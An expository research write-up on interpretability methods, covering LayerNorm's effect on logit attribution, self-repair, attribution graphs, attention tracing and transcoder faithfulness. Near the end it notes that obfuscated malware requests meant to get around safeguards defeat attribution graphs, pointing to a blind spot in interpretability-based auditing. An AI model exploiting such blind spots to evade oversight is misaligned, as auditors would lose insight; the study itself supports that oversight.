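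$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\big[W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\big]\,x + \big[W\beta + b\big]$$

Both brackets contain only weights. An analyst can compute them once and use them as a new matrix and bias without changing the model's output.

That leaves $1/\sigma(x)$, which no matrix can absorb. Doubling a matrix's input doubles its output, but doubling $x$ also doubles $\sigma(x)$, so $x/\sigma(x)$ doesn't change. (This is also why SoLU's extra LayerNorm could restore the features that SoLU had shrunk.) Freezing replaces $\sigma(x)$ with the number recorded on one run, which makes the whole expression linear for that run.

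### Changing every logit by changing the vector's size

A component can affect the output without writing anything the unembedding reads. The arithmetic is easiest with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries. Suppose the final stream vector is (1, 1, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with unembedding

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

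The third column is zero, so no token's score depends directly on the third entry. The root mean square of (1, 1, 1) is 1, which gives logits of 3, 1 and −2. Token A has a probability of 88%.

If one more component adds (0, 0, 4), the vector becomes (1, 1, 5), whose root mean square is $\sqrt{27/3} = 3$. Dividing by 3 gives (0.33, 0.33, 1.67), and the logits become 1, 0.33 and −0.67. The tokens keep their order, but every logit is a third of its former size and A's probability has dropped to 59%.

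Two common measures disagree about what this component did. A component's direct effect is its effect on the output that doesn't pass through any other component. Baroni and colleagues compute it by subtracting the component's output $c$ from the final vector $r$ and normalizing again:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r-c)$$

Direct logit attribution is the usual shortcut. It divides $c$ by the scale recorded on the original run and multiplies by the unembedding:

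$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_{\text{cached}}(c)$$

For the component in the example, the direct effect is (−2, −0.67, 1.33) and the direct logit attribution is (0, 0, 0).

Baroni and colleagues computed both measures for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences, using the logit of the correct next token. The average gap between the measures was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In a version of the model without the division, the gap was exactly zero, which follows from the algebra.

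The 49% is an average, so it doesn't mean each head's attribution is off by half. It also depends on subtracting a head's entire output, including the part that is the same on every input. Replacing the output with its average across inputs would usually change the vector's size less and might give a smaller gap.

The one advantage of direct logit attribution is that the components' attributions, plus a constant, add up to the logits. Direct effects don't sum to the logits, because removing one component changes the scale for all the others. But computing a single component's exact direct effect takes only one extra normalization and one matrix multiplication, without rerunning the model. Analysts could use direct logit attribution to find candidates, then compute the direct effects of the ones they plan to write about.

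### Neurons that lower confidence

Real models contain neurons that work much like the component in the example. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay, which is standard in training, shrinks weights that don't help the model, so the large weights suggest that these neurons are useful somehow.

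The unembedding matrix in GPT-2 small turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 768 directions by how strongly the matrix responds to them. The response drops to nearly zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. The confidence neurons, which they call entropy neurons, write almost entirely into those directions. Their output makes the final vector longer, so the last LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

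Stolfo and colleagues tested this on 25,600 tokens of web text by replacing each neuron's activation with its average. They measured the change in loss once with the final LayerNorm working normally and once with its scale frozen. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six confidence neurons, freezing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. (The paper uses "direct effect" for the measurement with the scale frozen. Baroni and colleagues use the same term for a quantity in which the scale is free to change, so it is worth checking which one a paper means.)

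Models seem to use these neurons partly to hedge. When a text starts repeating an earlier passage, a model can predict the next token very confidently by copying. Stolfo and colleagues found that confidence neurons spread probability more evenly across tokens in these cases, which limits the loss if the repetition stops. More generally, neurons that lower confidence raised the loss when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

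The effect is modest, at least in GPT-2 medium. Baroni and colleagues removed its top three confidence neurons together, which reduced the entropy of the predictions (how spread out they are) by just over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In GPT-2 XL, removing the top three shifted confidence in the opposite direction, and the researchers don't explain why.

### Normalization's share of self-repair

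When researchers ablate one component, the output often changes less than its contribution would suggest, which is called self-repair. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are one cause. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also saw self-repair when they ablated heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and the MLP layer run in parallel and only the final LayerNorm comes after them. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair.

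A short formula explains this. Let $S$ be the scale that the final LayerNorm divides by before the ablation and $S'$ the scale afterward. If the ablation changes the head's direct logit attribution by $\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$, then the correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and deleting the head makes the scale 2% smaller, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit drops by only 0.21. The first term offsets more than half of the second because the small percentage change applies to the whole logit.

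The scale usually shrinks when a useful head is ablated, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its contribution was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. For another head in that layer, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit where the head had been helping.

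They estimate that normalization accounts for "possibly 30%" of self-repair. "Repair" is misleading for this part, since no other component does what the ablated head did. The division just amplifies whatever is left in the stream, including a wrong answer if the remaining components favor one.

Backup heads may be partly an illusion created by rescaling. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name mover heads reduced the gap between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then measured each backup head's "growth", which is how much more it mattered to ablate that head once the name movers were gone.

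They repeated the measurement with the scale of every LayerNorm in the model frozen at its value from the intact run. The backup heads' average growth fell from 0.076 to 0.062, about 81% of its original value. The other heads' average growth fell from about zero to −0.030, so freezing the scales widened the gap between the backup heads and the others. The backup heads do respond to the loss of the name movers, and normalization adds some growth to heads in general.

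The remaining 19% and Rushing and Nanda's 30% measure different quantities. Gong and colleagues measured changes in the whole output distribution, on one task, for heads that other researchers had already identified as backups. Rushing and Nanda measured the correct token's logit across ordinary text. Both results suggest that normalization's share is less than half, but large enough to distort a comparison between two heads of similar importance.

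### What one LayerNorm could compute in principle

The division in normalization can rescale the logits, which is fairly simple, but it can also produce more complicated functions. Winsor showed this in toy models, and *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) proves that LayerNorm is a nonlinear transformation and studies what networks can represent with it.

Addition modulo 2 is a good test, because no embedding table followed by plain addition can solve it. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, and let their embeddings add up to the vector $(s, -s, 1, -1)$ with $s = a+b-1$. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(s^2+1)/2}$, so the third entry after LayerNorm is

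$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(s^2+1)/2}}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $s$ is 1 or −1 and the result is 1. If they differ, $s$ is 0 and the result is 1.41. A readout that checks whether the third entry is above 1.2 therefore gives the right answer in all four cases. The network has no attention or MLP layer, and if we froze the scale, the third entry would no longer depend on $a$ or $b$.

This shows what LayerNorm can do when someone chooses the vectors. A language model has thousands of MLP neurons per layer that can do the same thing more easily, so there is little reason to expect a trained model to use LayerNorm this way. The best evidence on whether it does comes from removing the division.

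### GPT-2 without the division

Baroni and colleagues gradually replaced the division with a fixed average, and this worked on all four sizes of GPT-2. They started with the LayerNorms that feed the MLP layers, then changed those that feed the attention layers, and changed the final LayerNorm last. This took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest. The table compares the average loss of the resulting models with that of control models, which kept their normalization. The loss was measured on the kind of web text used for the extra training and on the Pile, a more varied collection, after the researchers filtered out sequences with certain unusual tokens.

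| Model | Web text, division kept | Web text, division removed | Filtered Pile, division kept | Filtered Pile, division removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The difference is between 0.01 and 0.07 in every case. A difference of 0.025 is like having to choose among 2.5% more equally likely tokens. If LayerNorm were doing something complicated that the rest of the network couldn't learn, the difference would presumably be much larger. But longer training didn't eliminate the difference, so the division seems to provide a small benefit that the other layers can't fully replace.

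Removing the division disabled the confidence neurons, as Stolfo and colleagues' account predicts. In GPT-2 medium, the same three neurons still had large weights and still wrote mostly into directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, but replacing their activations with averages no longer changed the loss. This strongly confirms the mechanism, because the neurons lost their effect while their weight pattern stayed almost intact.

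GPT-2 medium also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration gap, the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The lost neurons are only part of the reason. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three confidence neurons in the control version of GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the model without the division, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, the calibration gap barely changed, from 0.022 to 0.025.

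Removing the division also didn't make attribution patching more accurate. Ordinary patching needs a separate run of the model for each activation tested, while attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output. People had blamed LayerNorm for errors in these estimates because stretching a vector doesn't change its normalized value, so the gradient in that direction is zero. But when Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching on 480 Mary-and-John prompts, the estimates were no more accurate without the division than in the control model. Most of the error must come from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention or the activation functions in the MLP layers.

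These models are imperfect substitutes for the originals. In the original GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, several times the length at other positions. Without the division, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token also falls, from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in a model without the division needs to be checked in the original.

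### An average loss of 130

GPT-2 XL's average loss on the unfiltered Pile rose from 2.44 to 130.22 after the division was removed. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8, so judging by this average, the modified model seems far worse than guessing.

The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Three of the 10,000 test sequences caused almost the entire increase in the average. To raise it that much, their loss must have been roughly 426,000 per token, and on single tokens it reached millions. These sequences contained characters such as tabs and form feeds, which didn't occur in the text used for the extra training. In one passage of program code, the loss jumped from 11 on one token to about 600,000 on the next, then mostly stayed in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

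The control model, with the same extra training, had an average loss of 2.47 on the same data, so unfamiliar characters alone don't explain the failure. A working LayerNorm makes losses as large as those in the failure practically impossible. After the division and before the learned scale and shift, GPT-2 XL's final vector always has a length of about $\sqrt{1600} = 40$. The gap between two logits therefore can't exceed 40 times the distance between the two tokens' rows in the folded unembedding, plus a constant. A fixed denominator sets no such limit, so a vector that grows out of control in the layers produces equally extreme logits.

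This may be the most important thing normalization does in these models, and the losses in the table don't show it. The average loss is 2.40 with the unusual tokens filtered out, which suggests that almost nothing has changed, but 130 with them included, which suggests that the model is useless. Three failures in 10,000 could matter more to an auditor than the other 9,997 results, so anyone who removes or freezes a component should report the median and the worst cases along with the average, and should include inputs unlike the ones used for any retraining.

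### Models larger than GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues stopped at GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They had to retune the procedure for the two larger models, and an early version that worked on GPT-2 small failed on larger models. Their results make it plausible that normalization could also be removed from a modern model with little compute, but GPT-2 is a 2019 design and the procedure may not scale.

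Stolfo and colleagues found direct evidence that larger models use normalization to control confidence. They identified confidence neurons in LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, among others. In LLaMA2 7B, the neurons that wrote mostly into the 40 directions to which the unembedding is least sensitive acted mostly through the final normalization. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, which does not change the mechanism.

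In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that normalization plays a much smaller role in self-repair. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. When the researchers moved those neurons' activations toward their values for the opposite statement, many later neurons that had worked against the verdict opposed it less, and some began to support it.

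In three of the models, they calculated that the final normalization could explain at most 4.5% of this change for the clearest example. In half of the cases, the change predicted from rescaling was in the wrong direction. Some neurons' effects also changed sign, which dividing by a positive number can't cause. Under the strongest intervention, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from reducing the right answer's lead by 1.42 to increasing it by 1.22.

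The 4.5% and 30% figures come from different interventions, so they don't conflict. Deleting a component usually shortens the stream vector, so normalization amplifies everything that remains. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced activations with other values, some larger than the originals, and in several cases the vector got longer. They say their limit doesn't apply to deletion. Normalization's share of self-repair after an ordinary ablation in a model of this size is still unknown.

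Other studies train models from scratch with something else in place of normalization. One replacement, Dynamic Tanh, applies $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$ to each entry separately, and its designers reported that it matched normalization in large models. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, got mixed results in models of up to 3.78 billion parameters. With 1 million tokens of training text, Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss of a 64-million-parameter model by 27%, apparently because it prevented overfitting. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss at every size, by 28% for the largest model. But every model had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, and about 20 is typical, so these results are weak evidence about fully trained models. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that Derf, another such function, consistently beat LayerNorm on images,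 language, speech and DNA.

These results show that a transformer can learn without dividing by a shared scale, but not that it can learn without any nonlinear step in that position, since tanh and Derf are also nonlinear. A function that treats each entry separately would still make interpretability easier. In the three-number example, the component that wrote only to the third entry would have had no effect on the logits, because the unembedding doesn't use that entry. Its direct logit attribution would correctly be zero. Some researchers leave normalization out of small models entirely, so that a solver can check an explanation of the whole network.

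## What is lost when attention is frozen and reconstruction errors are set aside?

To make an attribution graph account exactly for the model's output on one prompt, the analyst freezes the normalization denominators and every attention pattern, and uses error nodes to hold whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The graph can still miss the computation that produced the answer.

### Building an attribution graph

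Ameisen and colleagues begin with a cross-layer transcoder, a learned substitute for all of a model's MLP layers at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^l$ is the stream at layer $l$, the feature activations $z^l$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat m^l$ are

$$z^l = \phi(E^l x^l), \qquad \hat m^l = \sum_{k \le l} D^{k\to l} z^k$$

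where $E^l$ and $D^{k\to l}$ are learned matrices and $\phi$ sets weak activations to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features. Only about a hundred are active at each token position, out of as many as 30 million.

A replacement model substitutes these reconstructions for the MLP layers. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The interpretability company Goodfire reports 59% for GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

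A substitute that often picks a different token does not reliably show why the original model gave a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators, and add the missing part of each MLP output, $\varepsilon^l = m^l - \hat m^l$, as an error node. If an MLP layer writes 5 in some direction and the active features supply 4.2, the error node supplies the other 0.8. With these corrections, every activation and logit matches the original model's.

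The influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is now the activation of $s$ times a fixed weight, so the total input to $t$ is a plain sum:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s z_s\, w_{s\to t} + \text{(token embeddings)} + \text{(error nodes)}$$

The constant $b_t$ combines the bias terms, which Mazur and colleagues leave out of their graphs.

The match is exact because each error node is set to whatever value makes the sum correct, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder works by the same steps as the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with every further layer. The frozen denominators may partly explain this. However, one feature's influence on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72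 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but an analyst still has to test each one on the model itself.

Graphs also show only active features, but a model sometimes behaves as it does because a feature stayed off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why it invents an answer about someone obscure, an analyst has to find out what kept those features off, but by default the graph has no nodes for them.

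### A correct graph with the explanation missing

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" at the first mention feed directly into the output "Sally". This is correct, since attention heads did carry the name from there, but the graph doesn't show why the heads attended to that word rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

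Simpler models predict "Sally" using an induction head, which attends to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". Freezing the attention pattern removes this comparison from the graph.

The same problem matters more in a multiple-choice question. Asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". The model must have worked out that 1945 was right, but that step affected the output by directing attention, so it isn't in the graph. An auditor couldn't tell from such a graph whether the model knows the answer or is copying a hint.

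Frozen attention can also make a word look irrelevant. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, "N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the attribution graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. So a low score in the graph is weak evidence that a word or feature didn't matter.

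### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. Their method relies on the form of an attention score before the softmax. Let $x_q$ be the normalized stream vector at the current position and $x_k$ the one at an earlier position. The score is

$$s = \frac{(W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k)}{\sqrt d} = x_q^\top M x_k, \qquad M = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt d}$$

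A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream rewrites each vector as a sum of active features, a bias and an error:

$$x_q = \sum_i z_i v_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j z'_j v_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are activations and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} z_i z'_j \,(v_i^\top M v_j) + \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

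Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features. If one feature has strength 2 at the current position, the other has strength 3 at the earlier position, and $v_i^\top M v_j$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. An analyst can sort the pairs by how much they add to see why the head gave the earlier position a high score.

The analyst also needs to know which heads to examine. In the original graphs, one arrow can combine many routes through heads in different layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them all, there are $13^6$, or about 4.8 million, routes across six layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one attention layer and splits into one contribution per head. To do this, they replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which don't make the MLP steps linear. The new graphs therefore explain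 attention better, but what they show about the MLP layers may hold only for the prompt being studied.

For "Aunt Sally", the method shows that the heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the 3–10% of heads that contributed most compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. Other heads normally seem to compensate, much as the backup heads do in the Mary-and-John task.

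In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to positions where "correct answer" features are active. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer, which supported this account. Part of the attention score comes from the bias at the current position, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even when the prompt doesn't call for one. Leaving out bias terms can therefore remove part of a mechanism.

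Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. Both groups read fairly similar features at "banana", so the main difference is which heads are active, and a graph with frozen attention leaves that out. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries was enough to flip the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

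### Competition, distance and leftover error

The list of pairs explains a single score, but the model uses attention weights, which depend on the scores of all positions. Suppose there are only two positions, "Sally" with a score of 4 and "sad" with a score of 1. The softmax gives "Sally" a weight of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%. If "sad" also scored 4, the weight would fall to 50%, even though the list for "Sally" had not changed. A pair that adds 2 to both scores would rank high in the list but have no effect on the weights. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but finding which other positions matter still takes manual inspection.

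Position is a further difficulty. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its place in the text, so the contribution of a feature pair depends on the distance between the two tokens. In a two-dimensional example with a rotation of 30 degrees per token, a pair that contributes 1 at distance zero contributes 0.87 at a distance of one token, 0 at three and −1 at six. This positional information isn't in the residual stream, so no feature there can represent it. Kamath and colleagues believe their method extends to such models, but they left position out of the "Aunt Sally" analysis, where it would matter if the text named several aunts.

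Reconstruction error also limits the method. Each vector has three parts (features, bias and error), so multiplying two vectors gives nine kinds of term, five of which contain an error. In the World War II example, the researchers could see that the "correct answer" features drew on features for 1945 and for the end of the war. They couldn't trace the connection further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

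### Replacing attention layers, or tracing them directly

If transcoders can stand in for MLP layers, something similar might work for attention. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried several designs and found evidence that a single attention behavior is often spread over several heads. When they forced each learned attention feature to use only one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. When they tried to replace a whole attention layer, they got some readable heads but ran into training problems they couldn't solve.

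He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further with a design called Lorsa. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads of each attention layer with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at each token. Each small head writes in only one direction, so its output is a single number:

$$z_n = \sum_{j \le n} A_{n,j}\,(w \cdot x_j)$$

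Here $w$ is the direction the head reads and $A_{n,j}$ is its attention pattern. The sum shows how much each earlier token contributed. In Llama-3.1-8B, for the prompt "36+62=", three such heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits 4 to 6, and one to last digits 6 to 8, which leaves 36 as the only match.

However, the small heads don't all have their own attention patterns. In Pythia-160M, 64 of them share each set of query and key weights, so each layer has 96 different sets. Giving the queries and keys fewer dimensions made the reconstruction much worse, so the rule that determines where a head attends may be complicated even when the information it moves is simple. In the 2026 version of the paper, He and colleagues also report an early attempt to make a whole toy transformer sparse, which revealed clear circuits.

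OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now generate circuit graphs from this combination for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The graphs include attention nodes, each with a list of the feature pairs that best explain where it attends. The models are "complete" in that both attention and MLP layers have a learned substitute, but the substitutes still don't reproduce everything, and using two sets of them creates a second source of reconstruction error.

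Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid substitutes altogether. Their method, ACC++, works on the original model and starts from the singular value decomposition of a head's query-key matrix, which splits the score into separate channels:

$$x_q^\top M x_k = \sum_c (x_q \cdot u_c)\,\sigma_c\,(v_c \cdot x_k)$$

Each channel $c$ reads a direction $u_c$ at the current position and a direction $v_c$ at the earlier one, with strength $\sigma_c$. Because the residual stream is a sum, ACC++ can treat each earlier component's output in each channel as a possible cause. It ranks these causes and removes them one at a time, recalculating the softmax over all positions, until the head no longer attends to the chosen token.

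The method handles competition between positions directly. It also folds rotary rotations and bias terms into the token vectors, so neither is left out. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, its circuits average 154 connections, compared with 639 for the method's predecessor.

These circuits show that one of the name mover heads receives different signals depending on the order of the names. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with something like "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues. An analysis that only identified the head would treat the two cases as the same mechanism.

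A language model writes the descriptions of these signals, and many signals have no usable description. By a fairly lenient test (a description had to fit the signal's strongest examples better than random text), 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also stops tracing at MLP layers. When Gemma-2 2B names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, ACC++ finds that the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal that makes a later head attend to "Dallas", but it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write that signal.

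| Method | What it explains about attention | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph with frozen attention | What information the heads moved | Why they looked there; MLP reconstruction error |
| Feature-pair attribution | Which features raised or lowered each score | Competition, unless someone inspects it by hand; position; error terms |
| Lorsa | What each of thousands of small heads moves, and from where | How the shared attention patterns form; its own reconstruction error |
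| Complete replacement model | The same, plus the feature pairs behind each pattern | Reconstruction error from both substitutes |
| ACC++ | Which earlier outputs made a head attend to a token | What happens inside MLP layers; the meaning of many signals |

ACC++ and transcoders each cover most of what the other skips, so an analyst could run both on the same prompt. Where ACC++ stops at an MLP layer, transcoder features might show what the layer responded to.

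### What sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce

Error nodes can be large and systematic, as in a case that Ameisen and colleagues describe. The model refused a request for malware written with irregular capitals and jumbled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders learn from typical text and do worst on unusual text, which people also use to try to get around a model's safeguards. An auditor should therefore expect attribution graphs to help least on these attempts, which are the prompts that matter most to an audit.

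The errors also affect behavior more than their size suggests. In one comparison, researchers replaced an activation with either its sparse autoencoder reconstruction or a random vector equally far from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did. The two should have had similar effects if the autoencoder left out only noise, so the missing part seems to lie in directions that later layers use.

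In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the variance in the reconstruction error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Missing features would produce this result. If the activation has a direction for chess but the autoencoder has no chess feature, the error contains that direction whenever the text is about chess, and a linear function can pick it out. A larger autoencoder could learn such features.

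No linear function of the activation predicts the other half of the variance, so it is harder to account for. Engels and colleagues warn that some parts of a model's activations may be harder for sparse autoencoders to learn, and that larger autoencoders might not solve the problem. Even for the predictable half, the linear function predicts when the autoencoder will fail and by how much, but someone still has to work out what the missing directions mean.

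Lorsa provides some evidence that the problem isn't specific to one tool. He et al. compared Lorsa's errors with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same attention layers. The two tended to fail in the same layers and on the same tokens, and their errors pointed in related directions. Lorsa predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the output, so their shared weakness probably comes from describing activations as a few active directions. If so, checking one against the other would miss whatever both leave out.

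An analyst can misunderstand a transcoder's features even when the transcoder reproduces an activation perfectly, and error nodes don't capture this kind of mistake. Ameisen and colleagues found an example when they studied addition, where they could check each feature on every possible problem. Judging by the text in which one feature appeared, they had labeled it as active for sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They ask how much worse such mistakes must be for features about refusal, where nobody can list every case.

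### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

A transcoder can also reproduce every activation while getting the steps wrong. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, first posted in February 2026, show this in a network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer computes

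$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $c$, $d$, $g$ and $h$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise, so the network needs two steps.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly but used no second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table with eight features in the first layer. Four activated on the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the final result directly. The other four activated when one of the pairs matched. The circuit therefore runs straight from the inputs to the answer, bypassing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Anyone who trusted it would predict that cutting the connection between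 the two layers does no harm, but in the real network the cut destroys the answer. A separate transcoder for each layer found the correct second step.

The reconstruction is perfect here, so the error nodes are all zero and can't reveal the mistake. A graph can therefore describe the wrong computation even when it has no reconstruction error.

Training a cross-layer transcoder favors a few early features that write to many layers over a chain of features that follows the model's own steps. Lange and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, while four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4. Some transcoders limit the number of active features instead of penalizing length. They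 also favor features that write to many layers, because each feature counts only once toward the limit.

Real models show signs of this, though there is no known correct answer to compare against. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained in a matching way had about the same number at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, but with separate transcoders the influence built up steadily. The Gemma comparison is weaker because its transcoders came from two projects and may differ in other ways.

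Separate and cross-layer transcoders can support opposite conclusions about the same behavior. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT software license, in which "sell" follows "sublicense, and/or". With separate transcoders, Lange and colleagues found general features for lists of present-tense verbs working with features for words like "sell". The cross-layer graph had no such verb features and looked like pure memorization. The verb features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts with similar lists and in none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", which suggests that they are real. But the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be right and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the separate transcoders. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that separate transcoders can make such mistakes, using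 the absolute-value function to construct a case in which a transcoder computes the same thing as the original model in a different way.

One reader of the February post asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the toy network give different answers, since a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. Such inputs should be easy to find. With $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the real network computes $e = 3$ and $i = 2$, although $c$ and $d$ are equal. Nothing in training a lookup table only on inputs of 1 and −1 would make it produce the same values. Lange replied that identical answers wouldn't be enough, because two programs can multiply any numbers correctly by different methods. The reader's standard is reasonable for predicting behavior, but finding out whether a model reasoned or recalled requires knowing its method.

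Another reader thought the license example showed only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The authors answered that the penalty makes such omissions systematic, but they had only one detailed case and were working on more.

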